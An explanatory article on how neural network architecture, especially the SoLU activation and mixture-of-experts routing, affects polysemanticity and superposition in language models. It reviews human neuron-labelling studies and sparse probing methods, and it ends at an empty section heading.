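# Using probes to test how neural network architecture affects polysemanticity and superposition

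## What are polysemanticity and superposition, and why might architecture change them?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the numbers inside such a network, how it arrives at its predictions. The natural unit to start from is the neuron, but many neurons respond to several things with no evident connection, so researchers can't label each neuron with one thing and read the computation off the labels. An Alignment Forum post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives the example of vision-model neurons that fire on both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases.

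A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features of the input. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. If that is right, polysemanticity depends partly on how many dimensions are available, and the network's design (its architecture) affects both that number and how much sharing hurts performance. The first researchers to compare architectures for polysemanticity read text samples and judged neurons by eye. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) proposed an automatic method, the sparse probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property of the text from at most a handful of neurons.

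### What a neuron is, and what it responds to

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers work on each token separately, and in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied they hold about two thirds of all parameters. Leaving out a normalising step, a feed-forward layer takes the token's vector $x$ and computes

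$$a = \sigma(W_{in}\,x + b), \qquad \text{output} = W_{out}\,a + c$$

Each row of $W_{in}$ holds the input weights of one neuron. The layer multiplies those weights with $x$, adds a bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinearity $\sigma$, for instance ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one entry of $a$, taken just after the nonlinearity. (Some newer layers multiply two such vectors entry by entry, a step called gating; there the neuron is the entry after the multiplication.)

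A neuron responds to a property of the text if its activation differs clearly between tokens that have the property and tokens that don't. Researchers have to choose a threshold for what counts as a clear difference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the source of most of the theory in this area, describes small trained networks in which many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small ones. Someone who looked only at the strongest activations of such a neuron would find a single meaning and miss the mixture in the weaker ones.

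The field has no agreed definition of a feature. Gurnee and colleagues mean an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. Elhage and colleagues lean towards a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which could include features nobody has named. The second sense is the relevant one for superposition, which concerns how much the network itself represents. It also makes it risky to call the inputs that activate a neuron or direction "unrelated", because they may share a feature the researcher doesn't recognise. A reader's comment under *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. Activation along the direction rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, so the researcher mistakenly labels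 it polysemantic.

### Rows, columns and counts

Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a direction. When feature $i$ is present with strength $s_i$, it adds $s_i f_i$ to the layer's activations, where $f_i$ is a list with one number per neuron. Side by side, these lists form a table $F$ with a row for every neuron and a column for every feature. Three terms that people often confuse describe different parts of this table.

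A neuron is polysemantic if its row in $F$ has sizeable entries for two or more unrelated features. A feature has a distributed representation if its column has sizeable entries in several rows, so that a combination of neurons carries it rather than a single neuron. Superposition means that $F$ has more columns than rows, counting only features that the layer actually represents. A single row is enough to show polysemanticity and a single column is enough to show a distributed representation, but neither is enough to show superposition.

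Polysemanticity and distributed representation can each occur without the other. If two neurons both fire for French text and nothing else, "French" has a distributed representation, but neither neuron is polysemantic. If two unrelated features both act on neuron 7 and no other neuron, neuron 7 is polysemantic, but neither feature is distributed. The older literature uses "distributed" more loosely; Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the word covers two different ideas, composition and superposition.

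A counting argument links superposition to polysemantic neurons. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 1,001 features. Each feature must act on at least one neuron to be represented, so at least one neuron must respond to two or more features. If those features are related, the neuron is arguably not polysemantic. The argument also guarantees only one shared neuron, because one neuron could in principle carry all the surplus features. Something similar happens in one of the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, where at moderate settings a few highly polysemantic neurons hold the less important features and most other neurons stay monosemantic. Two layers could therefore represent the same number of features but differ substantially in their share of polysemantic neurons.

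Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Take two neurons that both rest at an activation of 2, and two features. Feature A adds 1 to both neurons. Feature B adds 1 to the first neuron and subtracts 1 from the second. The activations are then (3, 3) for A alone, (3, 1) for B alone and (4, 2) for both together. The first neuron rises for both A and B, so it is polysemantic. But there are only two features in two dimensions, at right angles to each other, and a later layer can recover both without error from the sum and the difference of the two neurons. The features are only rotated, so that they lie along the diagonals of the space instead of along the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that a code can involve every neuron in every input and still have no superposition.

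Neurons can also appear polysemantic for other reasons. A network can multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ by approximating $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons then fire when either number is large, even though the problem has only two dimensions. Training can also make neurons polysemantic by accident. In the model of *Incidental polysemanticity*, a penalty on activations creates winner-take-all competition, so each feature tends to end up on one neuron. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the random starting weights can cause several features to end up on the same neuron even when each could have had its own.

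How much of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from these other causes is unknown. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* demonstrates no case in a real model, concedes that rotation doesn't explain neurons whose features are almost certainly unrelated, and guesses that superposition accounts for a substantial fraction of polysemanticity. Whatever that fraction is, labeling neurons doesn't establish how many features there are or how they are arranged, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes.

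### Why features line up with neurons, and why they share

As in the example above, where a rotation loses nothing, features in a purely linear layer would have no reason to line up with neurons. One could rotate the activations, build the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights, and get a network that behaves identically, so no set of axes would be special. The residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer, also has no special axes.

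A nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before it gives a different result from rotating them after it. This singles out the neuron axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. A neuron applies its cut-off to the sum of its inputs, so the simplest way for a layer to cut off or bend one feature independently of the others is to give that feature its own neurons. For example, computing absolute value as $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ takes two neurons for each number. When Elhage and colleagues trained a network with six neurons to compute the absolute values of three numbers, it learned this solution.

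Against this stands the pressure to represent more. For a linear network the loss behaves roughly like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert f_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(f_i\cdot f_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the error that arises when two features are not at right angles, so that one of them looks like a faint presence of the other. In a linear network the interference always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. A nonlinearity changes the balance, provided the features are rare.

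An example with three features in two dimensions shows why. Their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: $f_1=(1,0)$, $f_2=(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and $f_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the current point with that feature's direction and applying ReLU.

| Features present (strength 1) | Point in the plane | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
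|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the reading is perfect. When two are present, both read at half strength, and when all three are present, all the readings are zero. The average error therefore depends on how often features coincide. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently, two or more coincide on about 0.03% of inputs, and the average squared error is about 0.00015. Giving two features an axis each and dropping the third produces an error of about 0.01, roughly 65 times as much. If each is present on half of all inputs, the triangle's error is 0.56, while dropping a feature and always guessing one half for it gives 0.25. Sharing dimensions therefore reduces error only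 when features are rare. Each feature of the triangle gets two thirds of a dimension by the measure of Elhage and colleagues. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) states the general limit that no feature can use more than one dimension's worth of capacity, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions.

Rotating the triangle changes nothing, so the network that produces it has no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with ReLU on the hidden layer, including one with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present on at least half of the inputs, each neuron represented a single feature. At 20 to 50%, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. One of those three features activated both neurons, and the others activated one each. At 5 to 8%, all five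 neurons were polysemantic. Below 4%, each of the ten features corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. The absolute-value network behaved similarly with 100 inputs and 40 neurons. Every neuron represented a single feature at a frequency of 30%, a few were slightly polysemantic at 10%, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%.

Language has a huge number of rare features. For example, large models know of people whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. This makes superposition in language models plausible, but the idea is extrapolated from networks with a few dozen neurons and invented data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

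### Design choices that could shift the balance

If the theory is roughly right, anything that strengthens the pull towards single neurons, or weakens the pressure to share, should reduce polysemanticity. Four design choices are candidates:

- The activation function is what creates the privileged basis, so its shape affects how strong the pull is. If large entries suppress small ones, a feature concentrated on one neuron passes through and a feature spread thinly over many shrinks, which is the idea behind the function that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, designed for interpretability.
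- A wider layer has more neurons to give away, so fewer features need to share. But the supply of rare features may be close to endless, and a wider layer may simply take in more of them. In the toy models, with far more features than dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features represented and left the crowding where it was.
- Sparse routing splits a layer into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The computation per token then no longer limits the number of neurons so tightly. Neurons for German text need not run on French text, and the saving can pay for more neurons. Superposition exploits the fact that features are rarer than neuron activity. Routing exploits the same gap, and for that reason Elhage and colleagues expected these mixture-of-experts models to have less superposition.
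- Sparse weights leave most connections at zero. A neuron with few incoming connections has fewer ways to pick up unrelated features. The restriction also gives the axes of the residual stream a meaning that they otherwise lack, because a rotation would fill the zeros in. It is no guarantee, since a single incoming connection may already carry a mixture.

All four arguments are about incentives, which don't determine what training produces. The accidental mixing described above could persist even in a layer with more neurons than it needs to represent its features, and a design could reduce superposition without making its neurons easier for people to label.

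Testing any of this requires a definition of "fewer polysemantic neurons". This is easy in a toy model, because the experimenter invented the features and can read the table $F$ directly. In a language model, nobody has a list of the features that make up the table's columns. To compare two designs, one would have to count the features each neuron responds to at some fixed threshold and decide which of those features are unrelated. One would also have to choose between comparing the number of polysemantic neurons and comparing their share, since the designs may have different numbers of neurons. This leaves the question of what one could count instead, without a list of features.

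## How were architectures compared by human labelling?

Researchers can use human judgement when they have no list of the features a network represents. They show someone the text on which a neuron fires, ask whether a single idea explains it, and compare the share of neurons that pass in two architectures. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this method to test a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU). They reported that a person could quickly find a meaning for about 60% of the neurons in most of their SoLU models, compared with about 35% in matched models without SoLU.

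### How SoLU favours single neurons

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so GeLU multiplies each neuron's input by a factor that depends on that input alone. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with softmax, SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x), or for neuron $i$:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

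The factors across the whole layer now add up to 1, so one neuron can only have a large factor if the others have small ones. Suppose a layer has four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1). Since $e^4 \approx 54.6$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, the exponentials add up to about 114.6, and each 4 gets a factor of 0.48 while each 1 gets 0.02. Multiplying each input by its factor makes the large entries about 80 times the size of the small ones, up from 4 times. With inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), every neuron gets a factor of one quarter.

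| Input | After GeLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.85, 4.00, 0.85) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.94, 1.94, 1.94, 1.94) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |

In the last two rows, both inputs are vectors of length 4, so they could represent the same feature at the same strength, placed on one neuron or spread over four. GeLU nearly preserves the length of both. SoLU keeps 95% of the length of the first but only 25% of the second, and it would keep only $1/n$ for a feature spread evenly over a layer of $n$ neurons. This gives a network that uses the feature later an incentive to put it on one neuron.

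In preliminary experiments, the SoLU models seemed much easier to interpret, but they performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and performance dropped more in the larger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU. This standard step subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. With it, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. They did somewhat better at arithmetic and somewhat worse on a trivia test, with no general trend. All the main results come from models with the extra LayerNorm, but people judged the activations from before it.

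### Judging 660 neurons

Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models of 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers with baselines that had the same settings but the ordinary activation function. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model, and three of the authors acted as judges. For each neuron, a judge saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, that contained tokens on which the neuron fired heavily. Shades of red marked how strongly it fired on each token. The judge had 1 to 2 minutes to look for a theme, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music. The neurons came in random order, and the judges didn't know which model each belonged to.

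A further 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, to separate the effects of the two changes. That makes 660 neurons, or 11 to 22 hours of judging. The hours are manageable for one study, but they buy a small sample for each comparison. The standard error of the difference between two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from 60 neurons, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{60}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{60}}$$

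which comes to about 9 percentage points here.

| Models | Baseline | SoLU | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one size from 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% | about 25 | 9 |
| Those four sizes pooled | about 35% | about 60% | about 25 | 4 |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% | 9 | 9 |

The gap between SoLU and the baseline is hard to attribute to chance in models of up to 40 layers. It is nearly three standard errors at a single size and almost six when the four sizes are pooled. At 64 layers, the shares correspond to 25 of 60 neurons for SoLU and 20 of 60 for the baseline, a difference within the noise. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 8 points in the baseline's favour to 26 points in SoLU's.

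That interval only just includes the smaller models' 25-point gain, so the data don't establish that the benefit shrinks with size either. The drop from 25 points to 9 is about 1.6 standard errors. Elhage and colleagues treat the drop as real, and suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that 1 to 2 minutes of reading won't reveal. If that were the only cause, we would expect the baseline to drop too, but it stayed at 33%. Alternatively, they suggest that something about deep models or their training weakens the effect of SoLU. Labelling another 60 neurons per model would have been an easier first step than developing either explanation.

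The LayerNorm control scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model, roughly 12 points from each. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the LayerNorm alone may provide some of the benefit. But a 12-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, so the control could plausibly match either model. It remains unclear how much of the improvement comes from SoLU itself.

The standard errors account only for the random sampling of neurons, not for differences between training runs or judges. One judge marked about 20% of baseline neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%. All three marked about 60% of SoLU neurons, so the gap is 40 points for one judge and 20 for the others. In a discussion after the experiment, the team found that the stricter judge had been less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU shrinks small activations, so the stray ones this judge objected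 to would have looked fainter in the SoLU models, whether or not the rest of the network still used them.

The blinding may also have been imperfect. The forum summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* quotes a companion video in which the team calls the two kinds of model "just night and day different to look at". If the difference is that obvious, judges who had worked with SoLU models could sometimes have guessed which kind of model a neuron came from. The summary also recommends repeating the comparison with a larger sample. Reducing the standard error to 3 percentage points for one pair of models would require people to judge about 520 neurons from each model, which would take 17 to 35 hours. Gurnee and colleagues later proposed using sparse probes for this work.

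Some of the neurons do look convincing individually. In the one-layer SoLU model, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that appeared to fire precisely on base64, which encodes data as strings of mixed letters and digits. In a one-layer network, a neuron's output weights show fairly directly which next tokens it makes more likely. This neuron raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words, which independently supports the label. In larger models, they found three separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and another only for numbers that count people. They had made almost no progress on the early layers of ordinary models. But this part of the study was informal, and they did not run a matched search through the baselines.

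### What the strongest firings leave out

A neuron passes the test if one theme is evident among its strongest firings. *Softmax Linear Units* acknowledges that this is much weaker than having one meaning. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which presents an automatic way of describing neurons, makes a stronger claim. It uses a six-layer SoLU model as a test bed on the grounds that more neurons in SoLU models represent a single feature, which the judges in the SoLU study hadn't measured.

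The theme a reader finds in a neuron may depend on the text used to test it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers. They call these numbers neurons, although they are coordinates of the model's final output vector rather than entries inside a feed-forward layer. They fed in four collections of sentences, about 625,000 in all, and read the ten sentences from each collection with the highest value on a given coordinate. For coordinate 221, each list seems to show a clear theme when read alone. The top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and opened with a date, and those from novels had characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

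To see how common this was, two people labelled each of 87 sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been picked.

| How the ten sentences were picked | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on one coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Across the four collections, each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the collections, which are so different that a simple classifier can tell them apart from the model's output. They also attribute it to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic. People also see patterns readily. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets,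 and another reported 23 patterns in 40 sets.

The result for random directions applies only partly to neurons in a feed-forward layer. BERT's output vector has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to do better than random directions, but feed-forward neurons might. The BERT study also found that for about 2% of word-coordinate pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the coordinate in all four collections. This is much more than chance would produce if the collections were independent, so the study does not show that every pattern is an illusion. It does show that top examples can suggest a theme even when the direction has no stable meaning. The SoLU study included no random directions or random snippets among its 660 items, so its results can't be used to estimate how often its judges would have seen a theme where there was none.

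False positives of this kind, and errors caused by the lack of negative examples, would cancel out of the comparison if they were equally common in both models. Without negative examples, a judge may conclude that a neuron responds to music because they never see the music on which it does not fire. But SoLU changes the relation between strong and weak activations, so errors that come from looking only at strong activations may not be equally common in both models.

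Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) show in *Towards Monosemanticity* how much a unit's apparent meaning can vary with its activation. They trained a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that represents a layer's activations using a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text. The researchers picked this latent because it was unusually clean, yet the share of tokens in Arabic script falls from 98% when it is strongly active to 25% when it is barely active. A judge who saw only the top examples would have concluded that the latent had a single meaning.

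Bricken and colleagues divided the range of each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals and had a blinded author score samples from every part of the range. The median neuron of their one-layer ReLU model scored zero, meaning the author couldn't form any hypothesis about it. This is compatible with the SoLU study, in which most baseline neurons also failed. But the scoring was so laborious that it covered only 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, a small sample for ranking architectures.

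According to a later note in *Softmax Linear Units*, the researchers had hoped that a neuron with one meaning among its strongest activations would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for networks designed to make the large activations clean. They now call the measure "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" where the aim is monosemantic models. This problem is more serious than the small sample, because judging more neurons in the same way wouldn't fix it. A comment under the forum summary had already raised a more troubling possibility, that selecting models for looking interpretable may produce models that only appear so, while the important computation happens elsewhere.

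### Features that may survive in small activations

The extra LayerNorm provides a specific mechanism for this worry. LayerNorm divides a vector by its standard deviation, so shrinking every entry by the same factor doesn't change the result. It can therefore undo the way SoLU shrinks features spread across several neurons. For example, if a feature acts on neurons 1 and 3 out of four, SoLU turns a faint input (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) and a strong input (4, 0, 4, 0) into (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0). LayerNorm (without its learned scale and shift) turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1). The next layer receives the same signal both times, although someone who reads the activations before LayerNorm sees a fivefold difference.

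Now suppose neuron 2 fires strongly at the same time, making the input (1, 4, 1, 0). SoLU gives (0.04, 3.58, 0.04, 0), and LayerNorm turns this into (−0.57, 1.73, −0.57, −0.60). Neurons 1 and 4 now differ by 0.03, down from 2, so almost nothing remains of the spread-out feature. Elhage and colleagues suspect that SoLU models have two tiers of features: those on single neurons, which dominate whenever one of them is present, and those spread across neurons, which have a large effect only when no single-neuron feature is present and LayerNorm scales them back up. They call this smuggling superposition through in the smaller activations.

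The algebra has an odd consequence. The sum in the softmax is the same for every neuron on a given token, so LayerNorm cancels it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

A network that used the activation function $x \cdot e^x$ followed by LayerNorm would behave identically. But its activations before LayerNorm would be different, and each neuron's list of top snippets could also differ because the missing sum varies from token to token. Two networks that always make the same predictions could therefore have different shares of "interpretable" neurons.

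Elhage and colleagues looked for evidence of smuggling in examples from the whole range of activation, before and after LayerNorm. Their strong impression was that neurons which seemed interpretable had many more unrelated examples after LayerNorm, mostly among the weak activations. One author then sorted about a thousand examples for one neuron, which responds to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about body parts. Unrelated text was much more common among weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. He sorted the examples informally, knowing which came from before LayerNorm and which from after. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias but consider the effect too striking to be an artefact.

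The performance figures support the same conclusion, though less directly. SoLU alone made models worse, and performance recovered when LayerNorm was added, which could let superposition back in. Elhage and colleagues count this as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for preferring superposition over other explanations of polysemanticity. However, they had originally added LayerNorm because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and this could also explain the recovery. They claim only that smuggling superposition through LayerNorm explains at least part of it.

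Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, looked for smearing in a one-layer SoLU model during a hackathon. They took the weakest 10% of activations at each position, ablated the corresponding values after LayerNorm, and measured how much the model's loss rose. If weak activations carried hidden features, some of these ablations should have clearly raised the loss, but no such group stood out. They also examined positions where the layer as a whole mattered but no single neuron was prominent, and found that LayerNorm amplified these no more than random positions. They leave the question unresolved and warn that they hadn't checked their results carefully. The ablation test also seems insensitive to smearing, because removing any one value should do little harm if a feature is spread over hundreds of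 neurons.

There are good reasons to suspect smuggling, but it has been tested little. The evidence that SoLU changes something about what networks represent is better. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a "stitching" experiment, which joins the early part of one model to the late part of another with a small trained layer in between. Joining a SoLU model to a GeLU model, in either order, gave a higher loss than joining two GeLU models, and the increase was larger when the SoLU part came first. Two SoLU models joined more easily than two GeLU models, so it's unlikely that SoLU models are just hard to stitch. The two designs evidently represent text differently, but stitching can't show which has fewer polysemantic neurons.

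The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the smuggling as a sign that constraining one layer leaves the network's incentive for superposition in place, and as a reason to try constraining the whole network, such as with sparse weights. By 2023, several of the researchers behind SoLU had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Bricken and colleagues report that they had trained models in which exactly one neuron is active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

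Bricken and colleagues explain this with a toy model that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The input contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each is always followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Language models train on the same kind of loss, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. They conclude that changes of architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model. An architecture might still lower the share of polysemantic neurons, but to detect that, a test would have to count weak firings too and cover far more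 neurons than people can label.

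## How does a sparse probe measure the spread of a concept over neurons?

In sparse probing, researchers start with a concept they have already labelled in some text, such as "this token is a verb", and look for the neurons that best predict it. A human judge works in the opposite direction, starting with a neuron and looking for a theme in the text that activates it. If one neuron predicts the concept as well as fifty do, the concept is concentrated on that neuron. If the predictions keep improving as the probe uses more neurons, the concept is spread over several.

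Gurnee and colleagues propose this as a replacement for human judging, writing in a single sentence of their discussion that sparse probing "can be used to automatically test the effect of architectural changes" on how frequent polysemanticity and superposition are. They didn't run such a test, since their seven models all come from the Pythia family and differ mainly in size. In 2026, Herbst, Wermter and Lee used the method in *The Expert Strikes Back* to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) made a similar comparison for features linked to personalisation.

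### From labelled tokens to a score

For one concept and one layer, the procedure is:

1. Label a set of tokens, with $y=1$ if the token has the concept and $y=0$ if it doesn't.
2. Run the text through the model and record the layer's activations $a$ at each labelled token. Set some of the tokens aside for testing (a quarter of them in the study by Herbst and colleagues).
3. Using only the remaining tokens, choose a set $S$ of $k$ neurons.
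4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts $y$ from those $k$ activations.
5. Apply it to the test tokens and calculate the F1 score.

Researchers then repeat steps 3 to 5 for other values of $k$, and the whole procedure for other layers. The logistic regression gives each token a probability of having the concept,

$$P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_{j\in S} w_j a_j)}}$$

and the probe predicts the concept when this exceeds one half. Fitting it means finding the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ that make the training labels most probable, usually with a small penalty on large weights. With $k=1$, the fitted probe is just a threshold on one neuron.

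The F1 score combines precision, the share of the probe's positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of concept tokens that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Accuracy would be misleading for rare concepts. If 10% of tokens have the concept, a probe can be right 90% of the time by never predicting it, but its recall would be zero.

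This example has 40 tokens and two neurons that either fire (1) or don't (0). Kinds A and B are unrelated to the concept and to each other.

| Tokens | Number | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Kind A | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Kind B | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that reads only neuron 1 predicts the concept on 20 tokens and is right on 10 of them. Those 10 are all the tokens with the concept, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. Neuron 2 alone gives the same score. A probe that reads both neurons can require both to fire, for instance by checking whether $a_1 + a_2$ exceeds 1.5, which raises its F1 to 1.0. If the layer had a third neuron that fired on exactly the tokens with the concept, F1 would be 1.0 at $k=1$. For comparison, labelling all 40 tokens positive gives an F1 of 0.4.

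When neuron 1 fires, half of the tokens have the concept, so an unweighted logistic regression would give a probability of 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues weight the two classes equally, so each of the 10 concept tokens counts as much as three tokens without the concept. This raises the probability to 0.75, and the probe predicts the concept. Different weights or a different threshold would trade precision against recall.

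The example shows how a probe can detect polysemanticity. Neuron 1 scores badly because it also responds to kind A, which is included in the test tokens. Unlike the judgements in the SoLU study, a probe's score also depends on negative examples and weak activations. However, a probe can only test for concepts that somebody has labelled.

### Choosing the neurons

A layer of Pythia's largest model has 16,384 neurons, which form about 134 million pairs and 730 billion triples. That is too many to fit a probe to each, so most methods score each neuron and take the $k$ highest.

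The simplest score is the difference between the neuron's mean activation on tokens with the concept and its mean on tokens without it:

$$s_j = \left|\,\overline{a}_j^{\,(y=1)} - \overline{a}_j^{\,(y=0)}\right|$$

In the example above, neurons 1 and 2 each score $1 - 0.33 = 0.67$, and the dedicated neuron would score 1. Computing the score takes two averages per neuron and no training, but the result depends on the neuron's scale. Suppose one neuron averages 3 on the concept and 1 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 10 within each class. Another averages 0.5 on the concept and 0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first neuron scores four times as high, although the second separates the classes almost perfectly. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reduces this problem by first dividing each unit by its mean nonzero activation. Another remedy is the F-statistic (unrelated to the F1 score),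 which for two classes is proportional to $s_j^2$ divided by the variance within the classes. By this measure, the second neuron scores 2,500 times as high as the first.

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the label:

$$I(a_j; y) = H(a_j) - \sum_{c} P(y=c)\,H(a_j \mid y=c)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the activation is, and the sum subtracts the unpredictability that remains once the label is known. Gurnee and colleagues estimate mutual information with a method from Ross (2014), *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*. For each token, the method finds a near neighbour in activation among tokens with the same label, for instance the third closest, and counts how many tokens of any label are at least as close. If few of these tokens have a different label, the classes occupy different activation ranges and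 mutual information is high.

As Ross points out, mutual information detects any kind of relation, not just a shift in the mean, but a linear probe can't always use the relations that mutual information detects. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 or 2, equally often, on concept tokens and always 1 on an equal number of other tokens. The activation then determines the label completely, but a probe with one threshold can't get an F1 above 0.67, the same score as labelling every token positive.

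A different approach is to train a probe on all the neurons at once and rank them by the size of their weights, which *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) did with a combination of two penalties. The L1 penalty pushes weights to exactly zero:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot a_i+b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

(In this formula the labels are 1 and −1.) The other penalty, L2, adds up the squares of the weights and tends to keep groups of correlated neurons together. After the selection, researchers train a new probe on the chosen neurons, since the old weights depended on neurons that the new probe doesn't use. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ until the number of nonzero weights is within 5% of the target and then refits. The experiments ran for less than 15 hours in total, and that search took about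 8 of them.

Scoring neurons separately can select redundant neurons when $k$ exceeds 1. If the example also included an exact copy of neuron 1, all three neurons would have the same mean difference, so the top two could be neuron 1 and its copy. Together they give an F1 of 0.67, while neurons 1 and 2 give 1.0. Adaptive thresholding, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, reduces this risk. It trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on them, and repeats until one neuron remains. Each round accounts for the joint contribution of the remaining neurons, and one run covers a range of $k$. The method can still discard a neuron early that would have been useful later.

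### Proving that a set of neurons is the best

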